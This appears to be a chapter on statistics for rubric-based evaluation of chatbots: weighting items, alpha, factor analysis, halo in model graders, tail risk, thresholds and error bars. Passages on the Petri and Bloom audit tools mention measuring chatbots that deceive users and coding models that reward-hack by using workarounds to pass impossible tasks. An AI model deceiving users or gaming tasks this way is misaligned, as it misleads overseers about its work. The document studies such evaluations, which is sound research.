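In a simple average, a one-point gain in warmth cancels out a one-point loss in accuracy. Few people would accept that trade-off for medical advice, though they might for a birthday poem. A quality also gets more weight when more items measure it. If a researcher replaces the warmth item in a four-item cluster with separate items for kindness and support, warmth goes from a quarter of the average to two fifths.

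Items with equal weights can still have unequal effects on a ranking. Suppose accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, because nearly every reply gets a 5, and warmth scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the two are uncorrelated, warmth accounts for 94% of the variance in their average. Dividing each item's scores by their standard deviation would give the two items equal influence, but it would also magnify the errors in accuracy scores and make the value of an accurate reply depend on which other replies were in the test.

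Ali and colleagues tried two other sets of weights. One favoured developers, doubling the weight of ease of use among other changes, and put Writer ahead of Microsoft by 63.7 to 61.1. The other favoured governance and doubled the weight of monitoring and explainability. Applied to the published scores, it puts Microsoft ahead by 64.4 to 62.2. The platforms fell into the same three broad tiers under every set of weights. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because changing the weights can't change the overall ranking much when nearly all the items rank the platforms in the same way.

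Some ways of combining items limit how much a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. One is the geometric mean, which for four items is the fourth root of their product. It is lower than the ordinary mean when the scores are uneven.

| Scores on four items | Mean | Lowest score | At least 3 on every item | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.25 | 2 | Fails | 3.98 |
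| 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.25 | 4 | Passes | 4.23 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | Passes | 3.00 |

Using the lowest score makes sense if any serious weakness ruins the response. But it ignores every other item, and it is sensitive to error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a response that deserves a 4 on all four items will have a lowest score of about 3.5 on average. With ten items it would be about 3.2, so the same response would score lower on a longer rubric.

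A threshold is usually easier to defend, because a developer can explain why a reply that misstates the law should fail whatever its tone. Ali and colleagues recommend a similar rule for banks, in which a platform must meet governance requirements before its scores count. But a small error near the pass mark can change the result. A threshold also ignores differences above the mark, so a developer needs another measure to rank the replies that pass.

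The geometric mean is a compromise, but it assumes that the scale has a true zero, which a rating scale lacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, a reply with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has a geometric mean of 3.34 and ranks above a reply with four 3s. If the researcher had numbered the same five points from 0 to 4, the geometric means would be 0 for the first reply and 2 for the second, reversing the order even though the graders made the same judgements.

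### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha, named after Lee Cronbach, is the usual statistic for whether items belong together. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1. When the items have equal variances, the formula reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula, with items in place of graders and the average correlation between items in place of one grader's reliability. Alpha therefore depends on both the average correlation and the number of items.

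| Average correlation | 3 items | 5 items | 9 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Nine items that correlate with each other at only 0.3 have an alpha of 0.79. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, treats an alpha above 0.7 as acceptable, as many researchers do. But at a correlation of 0.3, about 70% of the variance in each item is unrelated to what the items share. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that the items are nearly interchangeable, though their average may be a decent measure of what they share.

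Alpha can also be high when the items measure two unrelated things. Suppose a "helpfulness" cluster has three items about warmth and three about accuracy, and the items correlate at 0.8 within each group and 0 between groups. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.32, which gives an alpha of 0.74. A researcher who reports only the alpha would seem to have a sound six-item measure of helpfulness, even though a reply's warmth doesn't predict its accuracy.

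Alpha is the wrong check for a formative index. A low value isn't a defect if the items are supposed to cover different things, and rewriting them until they correlate would make the index worse.

### What factor analysis can find

Factor analysis estimates a small number of underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations between items. If one factor explains them all, the correlation between two items is roughly the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.54. No single factor can reproduce the correlations between the six "helpfulness" items, and the analysis would give two factors with three items each.

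Exploratory factor analysis looks for groups of items whose scores vary together, and confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping specified in advance. Using the same scores for both would be circular. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), in which models answer a questionnaire about themselves, used runs 1 to 15 to find five factors and kept runs 16 to 30 to test them. Before averaging the items in each factor, the researchers reversed those with negative loadings. Otherwise, an item like "How confusing is this reply?" would cancel one like "How clear is this reply?".

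*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2024) gives an example from model grading. GPT-4o made 12,000 judgements of answers to the Arena-Hard requests on five criteria, and three factors explained about 64% of the variance. The table gives each criterion's loadings and the share of its variance that the three factors together explain.

| | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" | Variance explained |
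|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |

These loadings imply a correlation of about 0.85 between correctness and completeness, and about −0.28 between completeness and conciseness. An average of all five criteria would therefore be a poor reflective cluster, because a fuller answer would gain on completeness but lose on conciseness, and safety scores would be nearly unrelated to the rest. The average might still be a reasonable index if someone had decided that all five criteria mattered equally.

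The researchers chose the names of the factors, because the analysis produces only the loadings. The correlations behind the factor they called "Quality" would look the same whether good models write answers that are correct, complete and stylish, or a grader likes an answer's style and then rates it as correct.

The pattern also depends on the grader. *AuAu* gave language models scales that psychologists had developed for people. Some of the scales had an alpha above 0.7, but the models' answers did not fit the factor structures established in humans. Likewise, items that form clean clusters with human graders need another check before a model uses them.

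Factor analysis also needs a lot of data, and it sometimes fails. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a single factor to several benchmarks and found that TruthfulQA largely measured something else. When the paper extended the model to allow for extra correlations between benchmarks, the estimated residual variance for one benchmark, ARC, was negative, which is impossible for a variance.

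### Halo

Halo is the influence of a grader's overall impression on her scores for items she is supposed to judge separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated too highly to be separate judgements. Likewise, a grader who loves the joke in the letter to the sister may give the letter a 5 for accuracy without checking what it says about loans.

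*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units". A careful author can write criteria that don't overlap, but the scores may still be correlated because the same grader reads the same reply before answering each question.

Halo breaks the assumption that errors in different items are independent. Suppose five items all measure one quality, which has a variance of 0.5. Each score also contains the grader's overall impression, with a variance of 0.3, and an error specific to the item, with a variance of 0.2. The impression has nothing to do with the quality. Any two items then correlate at 0.8, which gives an alpha of 0.95. But the impression is the same in all five items, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the share of the average's variance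 that comes from real quality is only

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2/5) = 0.60

With 50 items, alpha would exceed 0.99, but this share would still be only 0.62. Averaging over graders helps only if their impressions differ.

Halo has an additional cause in model graders. When a model scores five items in one call, it writes the scores one after another, and each score affects the probabilities of the later ones.

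### Qualities that truly go together

Items can correlate highly without a halo effect, because replies that are good in one way are often good in others. For example, a chatbot that understands a request well is likely to answer it clearly and accurately. It is hard to separate this real correlation from the correlation created by the grader's overall impression.

Halo seems likely in the bank's comparison of platforms, but it is hard to establish. Treating the nine dimensions as items, Ali and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.98, which implies an average correlation of about 0.85 between dimensions. Eight of the dimensions had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, while ease of use had one of 0.66. The panel had seen live demonstrations by the vendors. Ali and colleagues conclude that a strong overall impression drove the scores and that the panel measured about one and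 a half things rather than nine.

That conclusion is too firm for ten platforms. The five best totalled at least 61.7 and the other five at most 43.0, so any two dimensions on which the first group beat the second would correlate highly. Ali and colleagues name memory and protocol support as two capabilities that shouldn't vary together so closely. Scores for these two correlate at 0.82 among the nine highest-scoring platforms, but at −0.31 among the top five. Five platforms are too few to estimate a correlation, but the panel evidently didn't give each of them the same score on every dimension. The large gap between the groups could come from impressive demonstrations or from better products.

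*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found similarly high correlations in model grading. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, compared answers to Arena-Hard requests on the same five criteria as the 2024 paper and then gave an overall verdict. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so the criteria were nearly interchangeable.

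Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the scores on the five criteria predicted the overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that the models don't follow their own rubric. But some of the unexplained variance may come from the prompt, which told each model to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand. The right weights could therefore differ between a request for code and a request for a poem, and a regression with fixed weights can't capture that difference. Some may also come from the software, which recorded a tie whenever it couldn't extract an answer.

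The criteria agreed closely with one another yet explained little of the verdict. These results are easier to reconcile if the correlations describe average scores for whole chatbots, because averaging cancels errors in single verdicts and a strong chatbot tends to beat a weak one on everything. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings of chatbots, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The 2024 paper analysed individual judgements, though from a different grader, and found much weaker links for safety and conciseness. Anyone who reports a correlation between items should therefore state whether it was calculated across responses or across systems.

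A researcher with two graders can separate personal halo from real correlation. Suppose one grader's clarity and accuracy scores correlate at 0.70, while that grader's clarity scores correlate with the other grader's accuracy scores at 0.40. Replies that are both clear and accurate raise both correlations, but a grader's private impression raises only the first. The difference of 0.30 is an estimate of the halo, though it excludes any impression the two graders share. Ali and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because the bank had not kept individual panel members' scores.

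Researchers can check whether one overall impression affects the scores on several items by changing a single feature of a reply, as in a validity test. If adding a false statement about loans lowers the warmth score as well as the accuracy score, the graders are letting one quality affect their score for another.

### A comparison that reversed

Sunkavalli had twelve models grade Portuguese and English school essays, then used a statistical model to remove the effect of real quality before measuring halo. The statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency. If a grader's scores for one essay are above the predictions on all five competencies, something about that essay has raised them together. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between the residuals (the actual scores minus the predicted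 ones). The raw correlations between competencies were much higher (0.48 to 0.79 for the grading models), but Sunkavalli doesn't count them as evidence of halo because good writers tend to do well on every competency.

In the analysis planned in advance, the models' halo on the Portuguese essays averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For comparison, the halo of trained raters averaged 0.15 across two English essay sets, close to zero on one and 0.26 on the other. The models seemed to show at least as much halo as people, but their average exceeded the human average by 0.116, only slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10.

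Because this comparison involved different essays, languages and criteria, Sunkavalli had eleven models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analyzed the models and people together.

| | Models, range | Models, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

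No model now showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters on either set. The human scores were the same as before, but the raters' halo rose from a range of 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed without the models to a range of 0.36 to 0.59 in the joint analysis. This is probably because the estimate of each essay's quality combines scores from eleven models and two people, so it mostly follows the models. Anything that affects only the human scores then ends up in the human residuals.

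Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits running the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. The question does remain open, because neither analysis provides a neutral estimate of what each essay deserved. Halo figures are therefore not comparable across studies that used different essays, criteria or sets of graders.

### Scoring the items together or separately

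The standard advice for avoiding halo, which comes from research on human raters, is to score one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* followed this advice in its main runs. Sunkavalli tested it on 125 Portuguese essays with six of the cheaper models. Scoring each of the five competencies in its own call lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, with a reduction in five of the six models. This is the most direct evidence that a simple change in procedure helps, but the test wasn't planned in advance, and less halo doesn't guarantee that the separate scores are more accurate.

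Scores given to criteria together aren't interchangeable with scores given one at a time. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring the criteria one at a time changed the numbers considerably but kept the chatbots in the same order. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared individual verdicts. On HealthBench, where each response has its own checklist of yes/no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them together or separately. But the differences were spread over many responses, so only 36% of responses kept all their verdicts. When it scored three skills from 1 to 5, it gave the same score 70% of the time. Random variation can't explain these differences, since the models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time on repeated runs of the same task.

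Reordering the list of criteria could alone change a verdict. The study shows that an item's score can depend on its neighbours. If a developer adds a tenth item to a rubric, the scores on the first nine may shift even though the responses and the wording of those nine items are the same. The study doesn't test for halo, because it doesn't measure whether the scores on different items moved closer together.

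The researchers also trained the models to score all the items in one call and give the same verdicts as when they scored each item separately. Qwen3-32B's agreement between the two procedures rose from 72% to 88% on a set of scientific questions, but it didn't improve on HealthBench. The training teaches a model to reproduce its separate verdicts with less computation, so it can't correct mistakes in those verdicts.

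Scoring five items separately takes five calls per response, and the same number of calls would let five different models each score all the items at once. Separate calls are better when someone will read the item scores, for example to tell a student that her grammar is fine but her argument is weak. If only the cluster average matters, using five models may be better, because averaging their scores reduces the effect of differences in severity, individual idiosyncrasies, and any halo that the models don't share.

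## Averaging over responses and graders

Evaluators still have to average the scores for a single item over many responses, and usually over several graders. Two sets of scores can have the same mean but justify opposite decisions. Suppose a grader scores 1,000 conversations with each of two chatbots for harmful behaviour, from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). Both chatbots average 1.09 if chatbot A gets a 10 for ten conversations and a 1 for the rest, while chatbot B gets a 2 for ninety conversations and a 1 for the rest.

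### Rare but severe scores

The two chatbots have the same mean because raising one score from 1 to 10 adds as much to the total as raising nine scores from 1 to 2. If a 10 stands for a usable plan to poison a colleague and a 2 for a tasteless joke, hardly anyone would consider one 10 only as bad as nine 2s. Some other summary statistics differ between the two chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
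|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 10 | 2 |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 1% | 0% |

The 95th percentile even makes B look worse, because fewer than 5% of A's conversations went wrong.

The mean is the right figure when small gains and losses add up, as when a company picks a chatbot for everyday letters. It also uses every score, so it can reveal a slight change across all the responses. Whether a chatbot is safe to release depends on the tail, the small share of worst scores, because 990 harmless conversations don't make up for one that leads to a poisoning. If 1% of conversations were severe cases, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would produce 10,000 of them daily. The rate in real use is rarely the same as in tests, though, since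 researchers usually write test scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

*SHARP* (2026) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same mean score for social harm (0.46 and 0.45, where higher is worse). But over the worst 5% of prompts, Claude averaged 3.78 and Gemini 3.50.

Tail statistics need a lot of data. Ten severe cases in 1,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) follows good practice by reporting both the share of 700 responses above a harm threshold and percentiles up to the 99th, but only seven responses lie above the 99th percentile.

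Finding no severe cases doesn't show that the rate is zero, either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent responses are all harmless, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 responses, the limit is 0.14%. Dividing 3 by the number of responses gives nearly the same limit.

A prompt that usually gets a harmless reply may occasionally get a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply with less compute than sampling thousands of replies. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it.

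### How Petri and Bloom report their scores

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that tests chatbots in made-up scenarios. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates everything else the chatbot encounters. A grader then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios with each of five auditors and had five graders score every transcript, so each chatbot was graded 2,775 times. It published the averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

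Anthropic warns that these averages are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because many of the scenarios aren't designed to provoke the behaviour in question. Suppose only 10 of 100 scenarios could lead a chatbot to deceive, and it averages 7 out of 10 on those and 1 on the rest, for an overall mean of 1.6. Adding 100 unrelated scenarios lowers the mean to 1.3, although the chatbot is as deceptive as before. For a closer study of whistleblowing, where a chatbot reports its own organisation to outsiders, Anthropic counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10.

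Bloom, a companion tool, generates many scenarios about one chosen behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each pairing of model and behaviour. Their main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more, but Bloom can also report the average score. Chatbots A and B would have the same average but elicitation rates of 1% and 0%.

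Both tools are still in use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Petri 3.0 incorporates Bloom. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

To check Bloom's grader, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, a rough 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation is 0.75 to 0.92. The correlation may also be slightly inflated. The researchers had refined the prompt by studying these two models' mistakes, and they chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which are easier to rank than similar ones.

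A rank correlation can't validate a threshold because it ignores how strict the grader is, and a strict grader would score far fewer runs at 7 or above. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most often on the low and high transcripts. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one scored a transcript low and the other scored it high.

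### What a threshold gains and loses

"Twelve runs in 100 scored 7 or more" is easier to interpret than a mean of 2.9. The share of scores at or above a threshold also doesn't assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced. But it treats a 7 like a 10 and a 6 like a 1, and it is sensitive to noise in scores near the threshold.

Random errors cancel out in a mean, but they can bias the share of transcripts that score at or above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7, and of 100 transcripts, 10 deserve an 8, 30 deserve a 6 and 60 deserve a 2. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1 before rounding, about 31% of the transcripts that deserve a 6 will score 7 or more, while only 7% of those that deserve an 8 will score below 7. The expected share is then 18.6% instead of 10%, and grading more transcripts won't correct it. The mean stays at 3.8. If 10 transcripts deserved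 a 9 and the other 90 a 2, the expected share would be 9.9%. A threshold therefore works best when few transcripts deserve scores near it.

Some graders are noisier than others. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same 50 transcripts five times each, Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 often did. The scenarios also added noise. Some provoked the behaviour on nearly every run and some on almost none, but those with middling averages could provoke it on one run and not on another.

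Averaging several gradings of each transcript before applying the threshold reduces the noise from the grader. In the example above, four independent gradings would lower the expected share from 18.6% to 14.7%.

A similar instability affects comparisons where the only outcomes are a win, a tie or a loss. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard requests, then repeated the grading with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the requests. Between two of the runs, 56 requests moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. Requests that had been exact ties in a separate run changed outcome 43% of the time, while those with the widest margins changed about 5% of the time.

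These scores may be good enough to compare two models but not to label individual responses, for example to pick out replies for a safety review. Even the overall score was too unstable for a crowded leaderboard, as three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

A threshold also discards information that could reveal a real effect. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to study reward hacking, in which a coding model uses a workaround to pass an impossible task. When they gave the auditor real code to draw on, scores on a 1-to-10 scale fell clearly for three of the four auditor-chatbot pairs. A yes/no rubric applied to the same transcripts also suggested a fall, but it wasn't statistically significant. Slater and colleagues attribute the difference to the coarser scale, though the two rubrics were also worded differently.

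### A score that no grader gave

If half a panel rates a joking letter to a sister as a 1 and the other half rates it as a 5, the mean is 3. A developer who sees only the mean may conclude that the letter is mediocre, although no grader rated it that way.

Averages over model graders have the same problem. Slater and colleagues average the scores of three graders, so a transcript with scores of 9, 9 and 2 gets 6.67 and would miss a threshold of 7, although two graders scored it well above that. A researcher who uses both a panel and a threshold needs to state whether the averaging or the threshold came first. In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1 graded each pair of answers in both orders. When it judged the pair a tie in one order and slightly preferred one answer in the other, the average was half a point, which counted as a win.

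Adding a standard deviation helps, but not always enough. Here are four possible sets of scores from eight graders.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 |

The standard deviation shows whether a panel is unanimous or deeply divided, but it can be the same for a panel split between 2 and 4 as for one where six graders agree and two don't. The full distribution shows the difference, and on a five-point scale it takes only five percentages to report.

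Results by group show who gave which score. If debt counsellors gave the 5s and family therapists the 1s, a company knows whom the letter suits. But if each profession is split evenly between 1s and 5s, both group means will be 3 and will hide the disagreement, as the overall mean did. Groups also need to be large enough, and the researcher should choose them before seeing the scores, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing eight people will nearly always find one that seems to explain their scores.

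A single number still makes sense when someone has to make one decision for everybody. A company that can send only one version of the letter has to weigh the people who would love the joke against those it would hurt. Taking the mean makes this weighing explicit, because it counts each grader equally and treats each step of the scale as the same size. A company that publishes only distributions leaves the weighing to its readers, and can later emphasise whichever part favours its chatbot. A company could also combine the mean with a limit on low scores, for example by deciding in advance to choose the version with the highest mean among those that no more than 5% of graders score as 1.

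The case is weaker when the company can decide differently for different requests. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a model to predict, for each prompt, which chatbots people would prefer. A system that used the model to send each request to a suitable chatbot came first in January 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. For the letter, the chatbot could ask the woman whether she wants a joke.

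### A reversal from unequal mixes

A chatbot can have a higher overall mean score than another even if it is worse at every kind of task. This can happen, for example, when each chatbot answers 100 prompts but with a different mix of creative and factual ones.

| | Creative prompts | Factual prompts | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 3.5 (20 prompts) | 4.5 (80 prompts) | 4.3 |
| Chatbot Y | 3.7 (80 prompts) | 4.7 (20 prompts) | 3.9 |

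Y scores 0.2 points higher than X on both factual and creative prompts, yet X leads by 0.4 overall. Both chatbots score a full point higher on factual prompts than on creative ones, and X's share of factual prompts is 60 percentage points larger. The difference in mix gives X an advantage of 0.6, which its lower scores on each kind of prompt reduce to 0.4. If both chatbots had the same mix of prompts, Y would lead by 0.2.

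Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) illustrates it with artificial data on a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms them within each age group. In a milder form, an effect disappears from the overall figures but doesn't reverse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased on one attribute made it more biased on others. The overall results showed no such harm, but in ambiguous contexts the models got significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

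Giving every chatbot the same prompts prevents the reversal, as long as no scores are missing. The mix of prompts can easily differ between chatbots when users choose which one to ask, or when a model refuses some requests and the researcher drops those requests.

Missing graders can have a similar effect. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) averaged two models' ratings of 893 Petri transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about weapons or hacking, so their scores generally came from the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, alone. If Opus 5 were one point stricter than Sol, those transcripts would score half a point higher than if both models had rated them.

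Even when every chatbot answers the same prompts, the mix of prompt types can decide which one wins if each is better at something different. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found no Claude model in the top 20 of an overall ranking, but three in the top five for data processing and analysis, which made up few of the prompts. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with nearly equal overall accuracy. The median gap between them was 1.24 percentage points overall, but 4.5 to 5.0 points within categories. Some of that increase is probably noise, because each category has fewer questions.

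No mix of scenarios is correct for every purpose. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which has 181 scenarios, describes the frequency of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour as "largely arbitrary". Scores also depend on how the auditor builds its scenarios. When Slater and colleagues gave a GPT-5.6 auditor material from a related benchmark, Grok 4.5's average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1, with the same chatbot and graders.

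### Error bars for scores that belong together

A 95% interval is roughly the mean plus or minus two standard errors. For n independent scores with standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n. Ratings of the same response aren't independent, and neither are responses to the same prompt. For example, if the request about the sister is hard, all ten replies to it may score low.

The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scores in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 prompts ten times each, its scores have a standard deviation of 1, and scores for the same prompt correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 500 scores give the same precision as about 91 independent ones. The standard error of the mean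 is 0.105, not the 0.045 that 500 independent scores would give. Grading one reply to each of 500 prompts would achieve 0.045 with the same number of gradings.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared the two calculations on real tests. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. In Petri's results, 2,775 gradings come from 111 scenarios, so an interval that treated every grading as independent could be up to five times too narrow.

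If every prompt has the same number of replies, a researcher can calculate the standard error by averaging the scores for each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of prompts. For more complicated data, a bootstrap draws whole prompts at random, with all their scores, and recalculates the mean thousands of times. Yorke used 20,000 such draws, and *evalci* (2026) describes software that does the same for any grouping. When two chatbots answer the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each prompt. If each mean has a standard error of 0.08 and the chatbots' scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.08, compared with 0.11 if the scores are treated as independent.

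Rates also need a clearly stated unit. Kaur discusses a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 328 prompts five times each. Anthropic reported that four prompts led to a response worse than a refusal, which gives a rate per prompt of 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive responses, though, and readers can't work out the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than a refusal.

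None of these intervals covers a bias that all the scores share. In one of Yorke's set-ups, GPT-4.1 gave its verdict without reasoning first, and two runs scored 49.30 and 49.42, while the standard set-up averaged 53.45 on the same answers. Repeating either set-up can't show which is closer to the truth. In the Petri tests, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other graders did, and having it grade more transcripts would only measure that leniency more precisely.

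### Figures to publish beside a mean

Kaur's template for reporting a safety test has 22 fields, which is more than most studies of writing quality need. The table below has a shorter set of fields, filled in for an invented example in which three model graders used a 1-to-5 scale to score a chatbot's replies to 170 prompts.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean, with an interval that groups scores by prompt | 3.8 (3.7 to 3.9) |
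| Percentage of scores at each point, from 1 to 5 | 4, 8, 20, 40, 28 |
| Worst cases, as a count, by a rule fixed in advance | At least two graders gave a 1 to 3 of 170 replies (0.4% to 5.1%) |
| Mean and number of prompts of each kind | Advice 3.5 (85), factual 4.1 (85) |
| Mean score from each grader | 3.5, 3.8, 4.1 |
| Missing scores | None of 510 |
| Unchanged rerun | Mean 3.8, with 24% of individual scores different |
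| Graders' versions, and severity against people on a dated sample | 0.3 points too strict on 30 replies, October 2026 |

The date matters because, as Sunkavalli points out, a provider can change or withdraw a model grader without notice. A small study can replace the row of percentages with a plot of every score beside the mean, like the ones Slater and colleagues use for sets of 20 runs. A file of the individual scores, labelled by prompt, response and grader, would let readers recalculate most of the table and try a different threshold or mix of prompts.

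## Using the scores as targets

Publishing a chatbot's mean score does not change how the chatbot writes. But a company can also use the score as a target, either by having the chatbot write several replies to each request and sending the one with the highest score, or by training the chatbot to write replies that score higher. The grader's errors then affect which replies people receive. If graders overrate long replies, a published mean will be a little wrong. Selecting replies by those graders' scores will give some people longer replies than they need, and training on the scores may produce a chatbot that writes long replies to everyone.

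### Choosing the best of sixteen

Suppose the chatbot writes sixteen replies to the woman and sends the one with the highest score. That reply is probably better than average, but the grader's random error probably helped it too, so its score overstates its quality. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, then for any reply

expected true deviation = reliability × observed deviation

where both deviations are distances from the average reply. Say the replies deserve 3 on average, their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the grader's errors have one of 0.5. Reliability is then 0.39. The highest of sixteen scores lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which here gives a score of 4.13. The expected quality of that reply is only 3.44.

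The next table measures the winner's lead over the average reply in standard deviations of true quality.

| Reliability | Lead according to the score | Real lead | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 89% |
| 0.39 | 2.83 | 1.10 | 62% |

The last column is the square root of reliability, which equals the correlation between score and quality. With a reliability of 0.39, the chatbot would have to write a little over 100 replies to match the gain of 1.58 that sixteen replies give with a more reliable grader. The lower reliability is often the realistic one, because one chatbot's replies to the same request tend to be similar, and reliability falls when responses differ little.

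Grading the winning reply again gives a fairer estimate of its quality than the score used to select it. A different grader is best, since the first may consistently overrate that reply. Likewise, a company that tries sixteen versions of a chatbot and keeps the best should grade that version again and publish the new score.

Regrading won't remove a bias that graders share. In the invented panel whose scores depend as much on length as on quality, the highest-scoring of sixteen texts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score. Quality accounts for 0.71 of that, length for another 0.71 and luck for 0.35.

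### Scores that look good while choices fail

A grader's scores can correlate fairly well with reference scores and still be a poor way to choose the best response. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Over all the responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given.

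Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. GPT-5 and the reference both gave low scores to every response to some prompts and high scores to every response to others, which doesn't help in choosing between four responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

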